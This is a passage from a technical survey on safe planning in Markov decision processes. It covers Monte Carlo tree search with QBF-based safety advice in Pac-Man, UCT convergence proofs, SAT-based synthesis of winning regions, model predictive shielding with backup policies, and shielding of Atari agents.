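A table becomes impractical as the number of ghosts grows, because each ghost multiplies the number of states by the number of squares it can occupy and by the number of its possible last moves. With only 30 open squares, Pac-Man and four ghosts have 24 million arrangements, not counting last moves, so the figure of $10^7$ for the small grid probably assumes fewer than four ghosts. If about 300 of the 756 squares in the classic grid are open, there are $300^5$ arrangements, or about $2.4\times10^{12}$. One round of recursion over all of them would take at least three months at the same speed, and the table would fill more than a terabyte. On a grid that size, checking from the current position makes more sense, and a QBF solver has the best chance of keeping up when the lookahead is short and distant ghosts are left out.

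## How does tree search use the set of safe actions?

Monte Carlo tree search chooses the best move from Pac-Man's safe action set. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues change the search in two places. A selection advice $\varphi$ limits the actions inside the search tree, and a simulation advice $\psi$ filters the random continuations below it. In Pac-Man, both are about avoiding ghosts, but $\varphi$ permits only actions that guarantee safety over a finite horizon, while $\psi$ accepts any sampled path on which Pac-Man survives.

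### One search, step by step

The pseudocode below plans one move. Each node $p$ is a path of length $|p|$ from the current state $s_0$. In the Pac-Man experiments, the horizon was $H=10$, the lookahead depth was $h=3$, and each search ran for 100 iterations with 100 samples at every new node.

```
tree = {s0}
repeat 100 times:
    p = s0
    while p is in the tree and |p| < H:
        s = last state of p
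        k = min(h, H - |p|)
        if store has no entry for (s, k):
            store[s, k] = all actions a whose formula for (s, a, k) is true
            if store[s, k] is empty: store[s, k] = all legal actions
        a = the action in store[s, k] with the highest UCT score at p
        draw the next state t from P(s, a)
        p = p followed by a, t
    if |p| = H:
        v = terminal reward of the last state of p
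    else:
        add p to the tree
        v = average reward of 100 continuations of p that satisfy psi
    go back up from p to s0, adding the reward of each action to v
    and updating the averages and visit counts on the way
play the action in store[s0, h] with the best average at s0
```

The UCT formula is the same as in plain MCTS, except that the maximum is taken over only the permitted actions. The next state still comes from the true distribution, so the advice doesn't change how the ghosts move. When the safe action set is empty, this version allows all legal actions.

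The line that sets $k$ shortens the check near the bottom of the tree to the number of steps that remain. A node at depth 9 has one step left, and a three-step check there would exclude actions because of dangers beyond the horizon.

### How many queries a move takes

The program needs a safe action set only at nodes where it chooses an action. In 100 iterations, these are the root and at most 99 of the new nodes, because the search ends once it adds the last one. With four actions per node, the program makes at most 400 QBF queries per move. At 10 milliseconds each, 400 queries would take four seconds.

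Without the store, every iteration would repeat the queries at each node on its way down, and the total could approach 4,000. The store works because the answer depends only on the state and the number of steps checked. Chakraborty's software likewise represents the selection advice as a function that takes a state and returns the permitted actions. Two nodes that end in the same state can share an entry, and so can two states that differ only in their pills. The entries also stay valid after the real move, so the next search can reuse them.

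Only the four queries at the root affect the safety of the next move. The planner plays one action from the root's safe set and then plans again, so the guarantee for the next $h$ steps is the same whether or not the search checks any other node. The remaining queries improve the value estimates. In the five-state model, for example, r at B leads straight to X, and a search that doesn't exclude r at B must try it at least once. If reaching X loses 500 points and one of the first ten visits to B plays r, the early average for l at A is about 50 points too low, because a sensible controller would never play r at B.

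This suggests a cheaper design for expensive checks: run them only at the root, as Chakraborty's later implementation does with its eight-step Storm check.

### Sampling continuations that survive

Plain MCTS first estimates a new node's value by random play, but random moves often run Pac-Man into a ghost even from a good position, so the estimates mostly measure how quickly random play gets him killed. With the simulation advice, the program averages only over continuations without a collision, so the estimate reflects how many pills Pac-Man can reach while he survives. If there is no such continuation, the node gets the value 0, which is the worst possible because Busatto-Gaston and colleagues scale all total rewards to between 0 and 1.

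The simplest way to find surviving continuations is rejection sampling: draw a random continuation, keep it if it satisfies $\psi$, and otherwise draw again. Let $w(p)$ be the probability of drawing path $p$, and let $Z$ be the total probability of all paths that satisfy $\psi$. Chakraborty shows that the program returns a satisfying path $p$ with probability

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} w(p)(1-Z)^{i-1}=\frac{w(p)}{Z}.$$

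Rejection therefore keeps the relative frequencies of the good paths. It takes $1/Z$ draws on average for each accepted continuation. One search needs up to 10,000 accepted continuations, which means about 50,000 draws if one in five survives and 10 million if one in a thousand does. The program needs a limit on the number of draws, or it would run forever at a node from which every path fails.

Alternatively, a solver can find the good paths. Every variable is now existential, so this is a SAT problem. The program fixes the variables that describe the path to the current node. An ordinary SAT solver would tend to return similar solutions repeatedly, so a sampler such as UniGen is useful because it returns each satisfying assignment with almost the same probability. A related tool, WeightGen, can weight the assignments so that likely ghost moves appear more often, and it keeps each probability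 within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of its target.

WeightGen's running time is polynomial in the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, but this ratio may be very large. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues bound it over $H$ steps by $(p_{\max}|A|/p_{\min})^H$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest transition probabilities. With four random ghosts, $p_{\min}$ can be 1/81 and $p_{\max}$ can be 1, so the bound for ten steps is about $10^{25}$. In their experiments they used UniGen instead because it was faster, although its sampling distribution differs slightly from that of random play.

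The difference between distributions can be large in other models. From A in the five-state model, five paths of two steps avoid X. The table compares three ways to sample them:

| Method | Samples that start with l | Samples that pass through D |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the bad transitions, rescale, then pick random actions | 50% | 5% |
| Reject random paths that reach X | 34% | 5% |
| Pick each good path equally often | 20% | 40% |

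Uniform sampling produces D eight times as often as it should because it doesn't account for the low probability of reaching D. The encoding must also give each path exactly one assignment. The chance bits in the QBF encoding violate this requirement whenever two bit patterns represent the same outcome, so a sampler needs a formula without those bits.

For Pac-Man, Chakraborty reports that rejection was much faster than SAT-based sampling and led to a similar win rate. Each rejection draw takes only a few simulated moves, while SAT-based sampling has to call a SAT solver. SAT-based sampling should be more useful when surviving paths are so rare that rejection hardly ever finds one.

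None of these methods guarantees safety, and all of them make dangerous states look better than they are. For example, every sampled continuation from D avoids X. In theory, this bias is tolerable because the sampled value counts as a single visit. After $n$ visits it makes up only $1/n$ of the node's average, and the other visits draw their outcomes from the true model. The bias matters more in a search of only 100 iterations. One move in Pac-Man can have up to 81 outcomes, so many nodes get only one or two visits, and the first estimate makes up at least half of their average.

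Applying the selection advice to the continuations as well would remove the bias, but the program would then have to compute a safe set at each of up to ten steps in 10,000 continuations. This could take as many as 400,000 queries per move instead of 400.

### What the convergence theorem says

Theorem 21 of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues states that the two kinds of advice preserve the long-run guarantees of MCTS. Let $V_n(s_0)$ be the average at the root after $n$ iterations, and let $\mathsf{Val}^H(s_0)$ be the best expected total reward over $H$ steps. Suppose that $\varphi$ is strongly enforceable and satisfies an "optimality assumption", meaning that it permits an optimal strategy. Then, for any simulation advice $\psi$,

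$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[V_n(s_0)]-\mathsf{Val}^H(s_0)\bigr|=O\!\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right),$$

and the probability that the search prefers a suboptimal action tends to zero.

The convergence proof starts with the tree of all paths of up to $H$ steps and removes every action that $\varphi$ forbids. Because $\varphi$ is strongly enforceable, the remaining actions keep all their outcomes and probabilities. A search under $\varphi$ therefore behaves exactly like plain MCTS on the pruned tree, with $\psi$ supplying the first estimates. Theorem 11 covers MCTS with any source of first estimates, so the search converges to the best value in the pruned tree.

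A strategy that fits in the pruned tree earns the same expected reward in the full tree, since it leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. If the pruned tree contains a strategy that is optimal in the full tree, the best values of the two trees are equal. Any action that is optimal in the pruned tree is then also optimal in the full tree. A search of the pruned tree therefore chooses an action that is suboptimal in the full tree no more often than it chooses one that is suboptimal in the pruned tree.

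### When the best plan takes a risk

The optimality assumption fails easily. In the five-state model with $H=2$, suppose r at A earns 10 points more than l and reaching X loses 500 points. Playing r and then l reaches X with probability 0.001, which loses 0.5 points on average, so this plan earns an average of 9.5 points more than playing l twice. But the safe action set for two steps at A is {l}, so pruning removes the best plan and the search cannot find it, however many iterations it runs.

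Busatto-Gaston and colleagues suggest a large enough penalty for losing. Here the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 points. More generally, a risky plan without random choices reaches an unsafe state with probability at least $q^H$, where $q$ is again the smallest non-zero transition probability. If the other rewards of two paths differ by at most $G$, any penalty above

$$\frac{G}{q^H}$$

makes every risky plan worse than every safe one, provided a safe one exists. This is often far more than necessary. It gives 100,000 for the example, and for ten steps against four random ghosts it gives more than $10^{21}$ points, even if the only other reward at stake is 100 points' worth of pills.

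A loss in Pac-Man subtracts 500 points, so the assumption probably fails in some positions. Suppose a shortcut saves one step, worth one point, and is fatal only if the ghosts make six particular turns at three-way crossings. The probability of this is 1/729, so the expected penalty is about 0.7 points. A planner that maximizes expected score should take the shortcut, unless the expected loss of points from future pills outweighs the remaining gain. The safe action set may still exclude it.

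When the assumption fails, the reduction to the pruned tree still holds, so the search converges to the best plan that the advice permits. If safety comes before reward, a designer should judge the search by that plan rather than by the original optimum in the theorem's guarantee.

A lookahead shorter than the horizon makes the assumption easier to satisfy. A shorter check never rejects an action that a longer one accepts, so the pruned tree still contains every plan that is safe for all $H$ steps. It may also contain higher-scoring plans. With $h=1$ in the example, r remains available at A, and the search can find the risky plan worth 9.5 points more.

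The shorter check may lead to a state such as D, where the safe action set is empty, so the safe sets alone no longer form a strategy that always has an action. Falling back to all legal actions ensures that an action is always available. This fallback permits some unsafe paths but never removes an outcome.

Chakraborty's Theorem 3.2 applies to any rule that assigns a set of permitted actions to each path. Pruning the other actions leaves the best value unchanged as long as at least one optimal strategy from the current state obeys the rule. A three-step check within a ten-step search therefore preserves the best value whenever some optimal plan is safe for ten steps, and sometimes even when none is.

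### A gap in the proof for UCT

Theorem 11, and through it Theorem 21, relies on Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári's original 2006 analysis of UCT. They treat each node as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the machines are the node's actions, and their payouts change over time because the search chooses better actions at the nodes below as it learns.

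The analysis is an induction from the bottom of the tree upwards and needs two conditions at every node. First, the expected average payout of each action must converge. Second, for some constant $C_p$ and large $n$, the probability that the total payout from $n$ plays differs from its expectation by more than $C_p\sqrt{n\ln(1/\delta)}$ must be at most $\delta$ in each direction. This second condition is called exponential concentration, because the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially. It holds in the bottom layer, where the payouts are independent. Kocsis and Szepesvári argued that if it holds for the actions at a node, it also holds for the node's overall average, and so for the layer above. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues proved that the induction still holds when each node has one sampled first estimate.

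Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the upward step is faulty. It uses a lemma about conditionally independent random variables, but the payouts at a node aren't independent, since earlier payouts guide the search and so affect later ones. The claim itself is also doubtful, because Shah and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári that exponential concentration fails even for an ordinary bandit with fixed payouts. Roughly, after $n$ plays, the player may have tried a machine only about $\ln n$ times. The chance that a good machine has looked bad all along is then about $e^{-c\ln n}=n^{-c}$ for some constant $c$, which falls only polynomially.

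Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use the same step, so their rate of $(\ln n)/n$ currently has no valid proof. In *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024) make the stronger claim that a logarithmic bonus isn't sufficient to prove convergence. That is too pessimistic if the question is only whether the search converges, not how fast.

A short argument shows that it does. Start one step above the horizon, where each action's average tends to its true value by the law of large numbers. The logarithm in the UCT bonus grows without limit, so the search tries every action infinitely often. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best action and a worse action $a$. Once all averages at node $p$ are within $\Delta/4$ of their limits, UCT can choose $a$ only while its bonus is at least $\Delta/2$, which means

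$$\mathsf{count}(p,a)\leq\frac{4C^2\ln\mathsf{count}(p)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The share of visits to bad actions therefore tends to zero, and the node's average tends to the value of its best action. In the layer above, the frequencies of the sampled outcomes approach their true probabilities, so the averages there also converge, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the root. A single initial estimate per node does not affect these limits.

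So the qualitative part of Theorem 21 still holds: the expected value at the root converges to the optimum, and the probability of preferring a bad action tends to zero. The pruning argument also holds, since it doesn't depend on how the search balances its actions.

To prove a convergence rate, Shah and colleagues replace UCT's bonus of $\sqrt{(\ln t)/s}$ with a constant times $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$, where $t$ counts the visits to the node and $s$ those to the action. As $t$ grows from 100 to 10,000, $\sqrt{\ln t}$ rises from 2.1 to 3.0, while $t^{1/4}$ rises from 3.2 to 10, so the search keeps trying neglected actions much more often. They prove that the search's bias then shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, apart from any error in the values at the horizon. Under this bound, halving the bias takes four times as many iterations, compared with a little over twice as many under the original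 claim.

The 2019 theorem by Shah and colleagues assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, so it does not apply to Pac-Man. Dam and colleagues prove the same rate for random outcomes. In *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025), Cömer, Blüml and colleagues also extend Shah and colleagues' analysis to random outcomes with fixed probabilities. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adapts this type of proof to a search that maximises a risk-sensitive score instead of the average reward.

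With such a bonus, a search on the pruned tree should have a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, though two differences from the analysis by Dam and colleagues still need checking. They assume a single best action at each node, while Pac-Man often has two equally good routes. Their search also reaches depth $H$ in every iteration, so their proof doesn't cover first estimates at shallower nodes. One bounded estimate per node is unlikely to change the rate, but nobody seems to have written out the proof.

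The rates also omit constants that can be enormous. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014) describes a chain of $D$ decisions. At each one, the player can continue or stop for a moderate reward, which shrinks the longer she waits. Only continuing every time earns the full reward of 1. UCT keeps returning to the early exits because the rewards it has found beyond them are worse. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects the proof that UCT can take extremely long to find the full reward. By the paper's inequalities, UCT needs at least 512 iterations to first reach the best ending of a ten-step chain. For twenty steps, the number of iterations has more than 400,000 digits, although a complete binary tree of that depth has only about a million leaves. The paper also proves similar, somewhat smaller bounds for a polynomial bonus and for the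 search used in AlphaGo.

A convergence theorem confirms that the advice introduces no permanent error when the optimality assumption holds, but it is little help in predicting how well Pac-Man plays with 100 iterations per move.

### Shallow minimax inside the search

Earlier work also checked a few steps exhaustively within a sampling-based search. *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, by Baier and Winands, does this for two-player board games using minimax, which examines every move and every reply to a fixed depth. MCTS is prone to shallow traps. A level-$k$ trap is a position with a tempting move after which the opponent can force a win within $k$ single moves. Sampling may miss the one winning reply, and even when the search finds it, averaging its result with those of other replies dilutes its effect.

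A three-step safety check examines the same moves as a search for level-5 traps, since after Pac-Man's first move the ghosts move three times and Pac-Man twice. Baier and Winands measured how common traps are by having their program play itself 1,000 times in each of four games and looking for level-3 traps at every turn. The traps were most frequent in Catch the Lion, a small chess-like game, followed by Breakthrough and Connect Four. In Othello they appeared only near the end, because the game usually lasts until the board is full. The value of a safety check would probably vary in a similar way. It would help a lot in a maze full of ghosts and hardly at all when the nearest ghost is ten squares away.

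They put minimax into three different phases of the search:

- **In the simulated games**, a shallow search picks each move, so the players take forced wins and avoid forced losses within its depth.
- **During selection**, a shallow search starts when a node reaches a set number of visits. It tests each move separately and records the ones that lose by force.
- **During backpropagation**, a shallow search starts only after the program has found a finished game in the tree, to see whether it can prove more positions won or lost.

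The selection variant is closest to $\varphi$, and Busatto-Gaston and colleagues acknowledge the connection. Their contribution is to state the property as a formula and have a solver do the case analysis, which the hybrids build into the search program. This lets a designer replace "avoid ghosts" with another property without rewriting the search.

The visit threshold could also reduce the number of QBF queries. Many of the 100 nodes in a Pac-Man search get only one or two visits, so a program that waited until the third visit, for example, could skip many of its 400 queries. The program would still need to check the root immediately. At other nodes, the delay would add only a few unrestricted visits, which don't affect the long-run averages.

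Pruning is easier to justify in board games than in a decision process. A move that loses by force against a perfect opponent can't be better than one that doesn't, so in theory, removing it never hurts the player. In a decision process, outcomes depend on chance rather than an opponent, so an action outside the safe set may lead to disaster once in a thousand times and still have the highest expected reward. This is why Busatto-Gaston and colleagues need an optimality assumption that isn't needed for board games.

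A search can also use the result of a shallow check without forbidding any actions. *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, a later paper by Baier and Winands, describes a variant that uses shallow minimax to set starting values that steer the search towards promising moves. A planner could similarly give actions in the safe set higher starting values. It could then still choose the risky plan worth 9.5 points more, but it could no longer guarantee that the action it plays is safe.

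## What happens beyond the horizon, or when no action is safe?

In the five-state model, a controller that checks only one step ahead may play r at A, which leads with probability 0.1 to D, where the safe action set is empty. In general, this can happen at any lookahead depth. An action that is safe for $h$ steps leads only to states in $W_{h-1}$, where the controller can guarantee $h-1$ more steps. But the next check again covers $h$ steps and succeeds only in $W_h$, so the safe action set is empty at any state in $W_{h-1}$ that is outside $W_h$. In the five-state model, D is the only such state for $h=1$. There are none for $h=2$ because $W_1$ and $W_2$ are equal, so a controller that starts at A and always checks two steps ahead never runs out of safe actions.

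In Pac-Man, the gap can be much longer. Suppose Pac-Man is in a long corridor with a ghost approaching from five squares away on each side. The ghosts can't turn around, so he can survive four more steps by staying near the middle, but the fifth is fatal. A three-step check finds safe moves now and after the next step. It returns the empty set only after the second step, although his death was already unavoidable at the start. A five-step check would return the empty set immediately, but he still couldn't escape. To keep him out of the corridor, the check must start before he enters it and look ahead to the moment the ghosts meet.

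### Falling back when the set is empty

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues fall back to allowing every legal action when the set is empty. With this fallback, the next $h$ steps can be made safe if the set at the root is non-empty, but otherwise there is no guarantee.

A loss lowers the score, so at D the search would still probably choose l, which reaches X 1% of the time, over r, which reaches it half the time. But a controller that plays r on every visit to A and l on every visit to D has a 0.1% risk of reaching X per visit to A, which grows to about 63% over a thousand visits. If it plays r at D too, the risk is 5% per visit to A, and it will more likely than not reach X within 14 visits.

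Allowing every action also gives up a guarantee that the controller still has. After an action that is safe for three steps, the next state is in $W_2$. Even if the three-step set is empty there, the two-step set contains at least the next action of the earlier plan. A better rule is to try $h$ steps, then $h-1$, and so on down to one, and to allow every action only if the one-step set is empty. No accident can then happen within $h$ steps of the last successful $h$-step check. In that time, a ghost may turn off at a crossing, so that the $h$-step check succeeds again. With four actions and $h=3$, this rule needs at most 12 queries instead of 4, and the additional formulas are shorter.

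If no action is safe for even one step, the controller can only limit the risk, for instance by choosing the action with the best chance of survival.

### When one step is enough

If every safe state has an action whose outcomes are all safe, a one-step check is enough to keep the controller safe forever, because each permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action.

Pac-Man with a single ghost and no deadlocks meets this condition. In a maze of narrow corridors without dead ends, every square has at least two exits, and one ghost can threaten only one of them at a time. A second ghost can block the other. The one-ghost check doesn't need a QBF solver, since the ghost has at most three legal moves and a program can check each one directly.

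In other models, the designer can make the condition true by treating more states as unsafe. If D counts as unsafe along with X, the remaining states A, B and C form the winning region, and each has an action that stays within it. A one-step check against this larger unsafe set permits l at A, l at B and both actions at C, so it never runs out of actions.

### Finding the winning region with short formulas

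Backward recursion finds the winning region if a program can list the states. If there are too many to list, the program has to describe sets of states with formulas. *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs* (Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl, 2013) compares several ways to do this for hardware circuits. The obvious method is to write the recursion itself as a QBF. After $n$ rounds, the formula contains $n$ copies of the transition rules and $2n$ quantifier alternations, so each round is harder than the one before.

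Their alternative keeps the number of alternations fixed. It maintains a candidate region $F$, described by clauses about a single state, which initially contains all safe states. The solver then searches for a state that doesn't belong there. For a decision process, the query is

$$\exists s\,\forall a\,\exists s':\quad F(s)\land T(s,a,s')\land\neg F(s').$$

If the formula is true, the solver returns a state $s$ from which every action has an outcome outside $F$. The program removes $s$ and searches again. If the formula is false, every state in $F$ has an action that is certain to stay in $F$, so $F$ is the winning region. Each query has two alternations no matter how many steps away the danger is, but this method needs more queries.

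Removing states one at a time would take far too long in a large model, so the program generalises each discovery. It starts with the complete bit pattern of $s$ and drops one bit at a time, as long as the shorter pattern matches no state that could still belong to the winning region. For a pattern $g$ and chance bits $u$, it can test this with

$$\exists s,a\,\forall u\,\exists s':\quad g(s)\land F(s)\land T(s,a,u,s')\land F(s').$$

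If the formula is false, no state in $F$ that matches the pattern has an action that is certain to keep the system in $F$, so the program can remove all the matching states together.

In the five-state model, with the bits $x$, $b$ and $c$ from the earlier encoding, the method takes only a few queries:

1. $F$ starts as $\neg x$, which covers A, B, C and D. The search returns D, whose pattern is $\neg x\land b\land c$.
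2. The program can drop $\neg x$, because $b\land c$ matches only D and an unused code that is already outside $F$. It can't drop $b$, since the pattern would then match B, which has a safe way back to A. Dropping $c$ would make the pattern match C, which is also safe.
3. The program adds the clause $\neg b\lor\neg c$, which leaves A, B and C.
4. The next search finds nothing, so {A, B, C} is the winning region.

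The Q-resolution proof for action r produced the same clause, but only for time 1. Here the clause holds at every time step, and the planner can reuse it for the rest of the game.

Generalisation could save much more in Pac-Man. If two ghosts trap him and the other two play no part, the program can drop the 20 bits that describe the uninvolved ghosts and remove about a million bit patterns with one clause. Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl found that generalising was often fast compared with finding the next state to remove, so they suggest computing several generalisations of each state found.

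Their own queries have a different quantifier order because the environment moves first in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of such circuits. The circuit reads its inputs before it sets its outputs, whereas Pac-Man commits to a move before he sees what the ghosts do. The order can change the answer, for example if one of the two actions at D is fatal and which one is decided at random there. A circuit would see which action is fatal and take the other, but an MDP controller has to choose without knowing.

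A synthesis tool can still handle an MDP if the state also records the action that the controller has just chosen. The environment then picks an outcome, and the controller sees it and chooses its next action. The winning region of this model is a set of state-action pairs, and the actions paired with a given state are exactly those that are safe forever from that state.

### QBF against paired SAT solvers

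Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl also replaced the QBF solver with two SAT solvers. One searches for a state in $F$ and an input for which some output leads outside $F$. The other searches for an output that keeps the circuit in $F$ despite that input. If it finds one, the program excludes that combination of state and input from later searches. Otherwise, the program removes the state from $F$, along with others from which the same input would force the circuit out of $F$.

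They tested both versions on bus arbiters, buffers, adders, multipliers, counters and barrel shifters (circuits that rotate a word by a chosen number of bits). They also ran a program based on binary decision diagrams, graphs that store Boolean functions and that most synthesis tools used at the time. The table shows how many seconds each method needed to find the winning region in five cases, with a limit of 10,000:

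| Specification | State bits | Decision diagrams | QBF solver | Paired SAT solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter, 2 masters | 28 | 0.6 | 2,400 | 21 |
| Buffer, 4 senders | 33 | 1.1 | 8,100 | 48 |
| Bus arbiter, 5 masters | 47 | 403 | over 10,000 | 278 |
| Barrel shifter, 128 bits | 129 | over 10,000 | 707 | 0.1 |
| Adder, 10 bits | 2 | 0.1 | 41 | over 10,000 |

The SAT solvers were faster in every group except the adders and multipliers. Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl suggest this was probably because SAT solvers could reuse work from one query to the next and report which part of an input caused a contradiction. The QBF solvers of 2013 could do neither. An optimisation that ignores states the finished circuit will never visit also cut the paired SAT solvers' time on the buffer from 6,200 seconds to 48.

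The follow-up work used SAT solvers for much of the search. In *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016) expanded some of the quantifiers in advance, which improved performance by more than a factor of ten. Their tool, Demiurge, won two medals in the synthesis competition SyntComp, where every other entry in 2014 and 2015 used decision diagrams.

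Another of the 2013 methods finds a region with a single QBF query. It fixes the number of clauses in advance and lets the solver choose their literals. Two clauses were enough for the adders, which it solved in a fraction of a second. But for the smallest buffer, the largest winning region took 111 clauses even after simplification, and a template of 100 clauses would have 4,300 free parameters. The method may also return a region smaller than the winning region. A smaller region is enough for a circuit, which needs only one safe strategy, but a shield built from it would forbid some safe actions.

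It is still unclear from this whether the method would work for Pac-Man. With four ghosts, his state takes 48 bits, about as many as the arbiter with five masters, but the adder shows that a problem with few state bits can still be hard. Even if the method worked, the result might be disappointing, because Busatto-Gaston and colleagues note that several ghosts may be able to trap Pac-Man whatever he does. From such a position no action is safe forever, so a shield based on the winning region would reject every move, while a three-step check could still identify any moves that guarantee three safe steps.

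### Ending the lookahead in a known safe set

A designer who can't compute the whole winning region may still know part of it. Let $K$ be a set of safe states in which the controller can remain forever, which control engineers call a control invariant set. The planner can then require the lookahead to end in $K$:

$$\forall s_1\,\exists a_1\cdots\forall s_h:\quad s_1,\dots,s_{h-1}\notin U\ \text{ and }\ s_h\in K.$$

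Only the condition on the last state is new, so the formula has as many alternations as before if $K$ is easy to describe. But an action that passes this test is safe forever, because the controller can follow its plan into $K$ and stay there. After taking such an action, the controller always has another that passes, because $h-1$ steps of the old plan remain and one more step inside $K$ completes a new plan of length $h$.

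In the five-state model, the controller can alternate between A and B forever by playing l, so let $K$ be {A, B}. With $h=1$, the test correctly permits l and rejects r at A. At C it permits l but rejects r, because r stays at C, which is outside $K$. With $h=2$ it also permits r at C, because the controller can stay there for one step and then go to A.

A longer lookahead therefore adds actions under this test but removes them under the ordinary check. The ordinary check permits every action that is safe forever, but it may also permit some traps. The test with $K$ permits no traps, though it may exclude some actions that are safe forever. If both return the same set for some $h$, that set contains exactly the actions that are safe forever. In the example, this happens in every state at $h=2$.

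Finding $K$ is the hard part. A robot or a car can often stop, and a parked car is safe if nothing else can hit it. Pac-Man has no obvious way to stop safely once several ghosts are in the maze, because they can reach any square where he might wait.

### Keeping a backup policy

In robotics, the designer often supplies both a safe set and a way to reach it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) combines a learned policy with a backup policy, each mapping states to actions. For a walking robot, the learned policy makes it run as fast as possible, and the backup policy slows it to a stop and keeps it standing.

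Before each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's action, followed by up to $N$ steps of the backup policy. If the backup policy reaches the known safe set without an accident, the state after the learned action is "recoverable" and the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The learned policy takes over again as soon as its next action passes the test, so the robot needn't stop completely.

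Bastani proves by induction that this keeps the system safe indefinitely. The system starts in a recoverable state. The shield allows the learned action only after confirming that the next state is recoverable. If the backup policy acts instead, it moves the system one step along a path to the safe set, so the next state is recoverable too. The argument holds even on a slow computer, because the shield can treat a simulation that runs out of time as a failure and let the backup policy act.

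The test also needs much less computation than a search over plans, because the backup policy leaves no later actions to choose. In Bastani's setting, where each action has only one outcome, the computation grows linearly with $N$. In an MDP, fixing the backup policy would replace every "there exists an action" in the safety condition with the policy's action, leaving only "for all" over the outcomes. A SAT solver could then search for a sequence of outcomes that makes the backup policy fail. However, the shield rejects an action whenever this policy can't recover, even if a better one could.

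Bastani tested the method on the cart-pole problem, in which a cart has to move right without letting the pole on top tip more than 0.15 radians. He trained the policies on runs of 200 steps, where even the unshielded policy was always safe. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy's safety rate fell to almost zero, while the shielded version stayed at 100%. A shield without the policy for returning to the safe set was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave that set.

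Random disturbances weaken the guarantee. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate the backup controller many times and draw a box around the states it reaches at each step. They allow the action if all the boxes are safe and the last one fits inside the safe set. They acknowledge that this doesn't ensure safety over an infinite run, because a large enough disturbance may occur at any step.

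In Li and Bastani's experiments, the shielded systems were always safe, but in the hardest environment they reached the goal about 20% less often. The formal guarantee is much weaker. With 1,500 samples of a four-dimensional state, the paper's sampling bound ensures with 99% confidence only that a box contains about 84% of possible outcomes. Li and Bastani also used two shortcuts that break the formal guarantee, and they still considered the program too slow for production systems.

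Later versions improve the recovery plan or the model but still need a safe set. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) retains the induction over recoverable states. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), the 2024 method looks for the way back to safety that earns the most reward but, like its predecessors, requires a description of the safe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the known dynamics with a statistical model and aims for a small, bounded risk. It still assumes the designer already has a backup policy and a set of states that this policy never leaves.

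### Looking further ahead by simulation

Without a safe set or a backup policy, the remaining option is to look further ahead. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) tested how well this works when a program runs the game forward. They had no formula for the games' rules, but they could save the emulator's state and try different moves from there.

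Their shield picks the action that the learned player ranks highest among those that begin a safe path of $H$ steps, where $H$ is the depth of the safety check. If no action does, it allows the player's original choice, much like the fallback of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues. The shield first simulates the player's own plan and tries alternatives only if that plan fails, so it adds little computation while the player behaves safely. It also stores unsafe paths from one step to the next.

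One safe path is enough here because the emulator is deterministic once a game has started. In a random environment, a test for one safe path would accept actions that are safe only with luck, and it would accept r at A for any number of steps.

With 18 actions, a complete search covers up to 1.9 million paths for five steps and about $3.6\times10^{12}$ for ten. Giacobbe and colleagues used five steps and tested each property from 30 starting positions. The results depended on how early a player has to act to prevent a violation:

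- **Shallow properties** are those where a safe strategy still exists at most ten frames before any violation. In the shooting game Assault, for example, the player can avoid overheating the gun by not firing in the last frame before it overheats. Both of the shielded players, DQN and IQN, satisfied all the shallow properties in every run.
- **Other properties** often need a much longer lookahead. In Bowling, the throw that misses all the pins happens hundreds of frames before the miss, so a five-step shield can't prevent it. For 26 properties, DQN failed in every run with or without the shield, and the same was true of IQN for 21.

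A program can also estimate the danger beyond the lookahead. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) learns a model of the game, a backup policy that tries to avoid violations, and "safety critics", which estimate the danger after the simulated steps. The critics play a role similar to that of the set $K$ but are learned estimates, so a low danger score at the end of the lookahead doesn't prove that the controller can stay safe from there.

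## When is a bound on the probability of harm a better rule?

The QBF test does not distinguish a one-in-a-million outcome from one that happens half the time. Chakraborty notes that the test may often be too restrictive. In the five-state model, it rejects r at A because of a 0.1% risk. At D it rejects both actions, and the resulting empty set gives the controller no reason to prefer l, even though l is far less dangerous than r.

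### The best chance of staying safe

Chakraborty's alternative is to calculate the highest probability of staying safe for $h$ steps after each action. Let $\eta_0(s)=1$ for every state outside $U$, and let $\eta_h(s)=0$ for every unsafe state and every $h$. For $h\geq 1$ and $s\notin U$, define

$$\eta_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a)(s')\,\eta_{h-1}(s'),\qquad \eta_h(s)=\max_a\,\eta_h(s,a).$$

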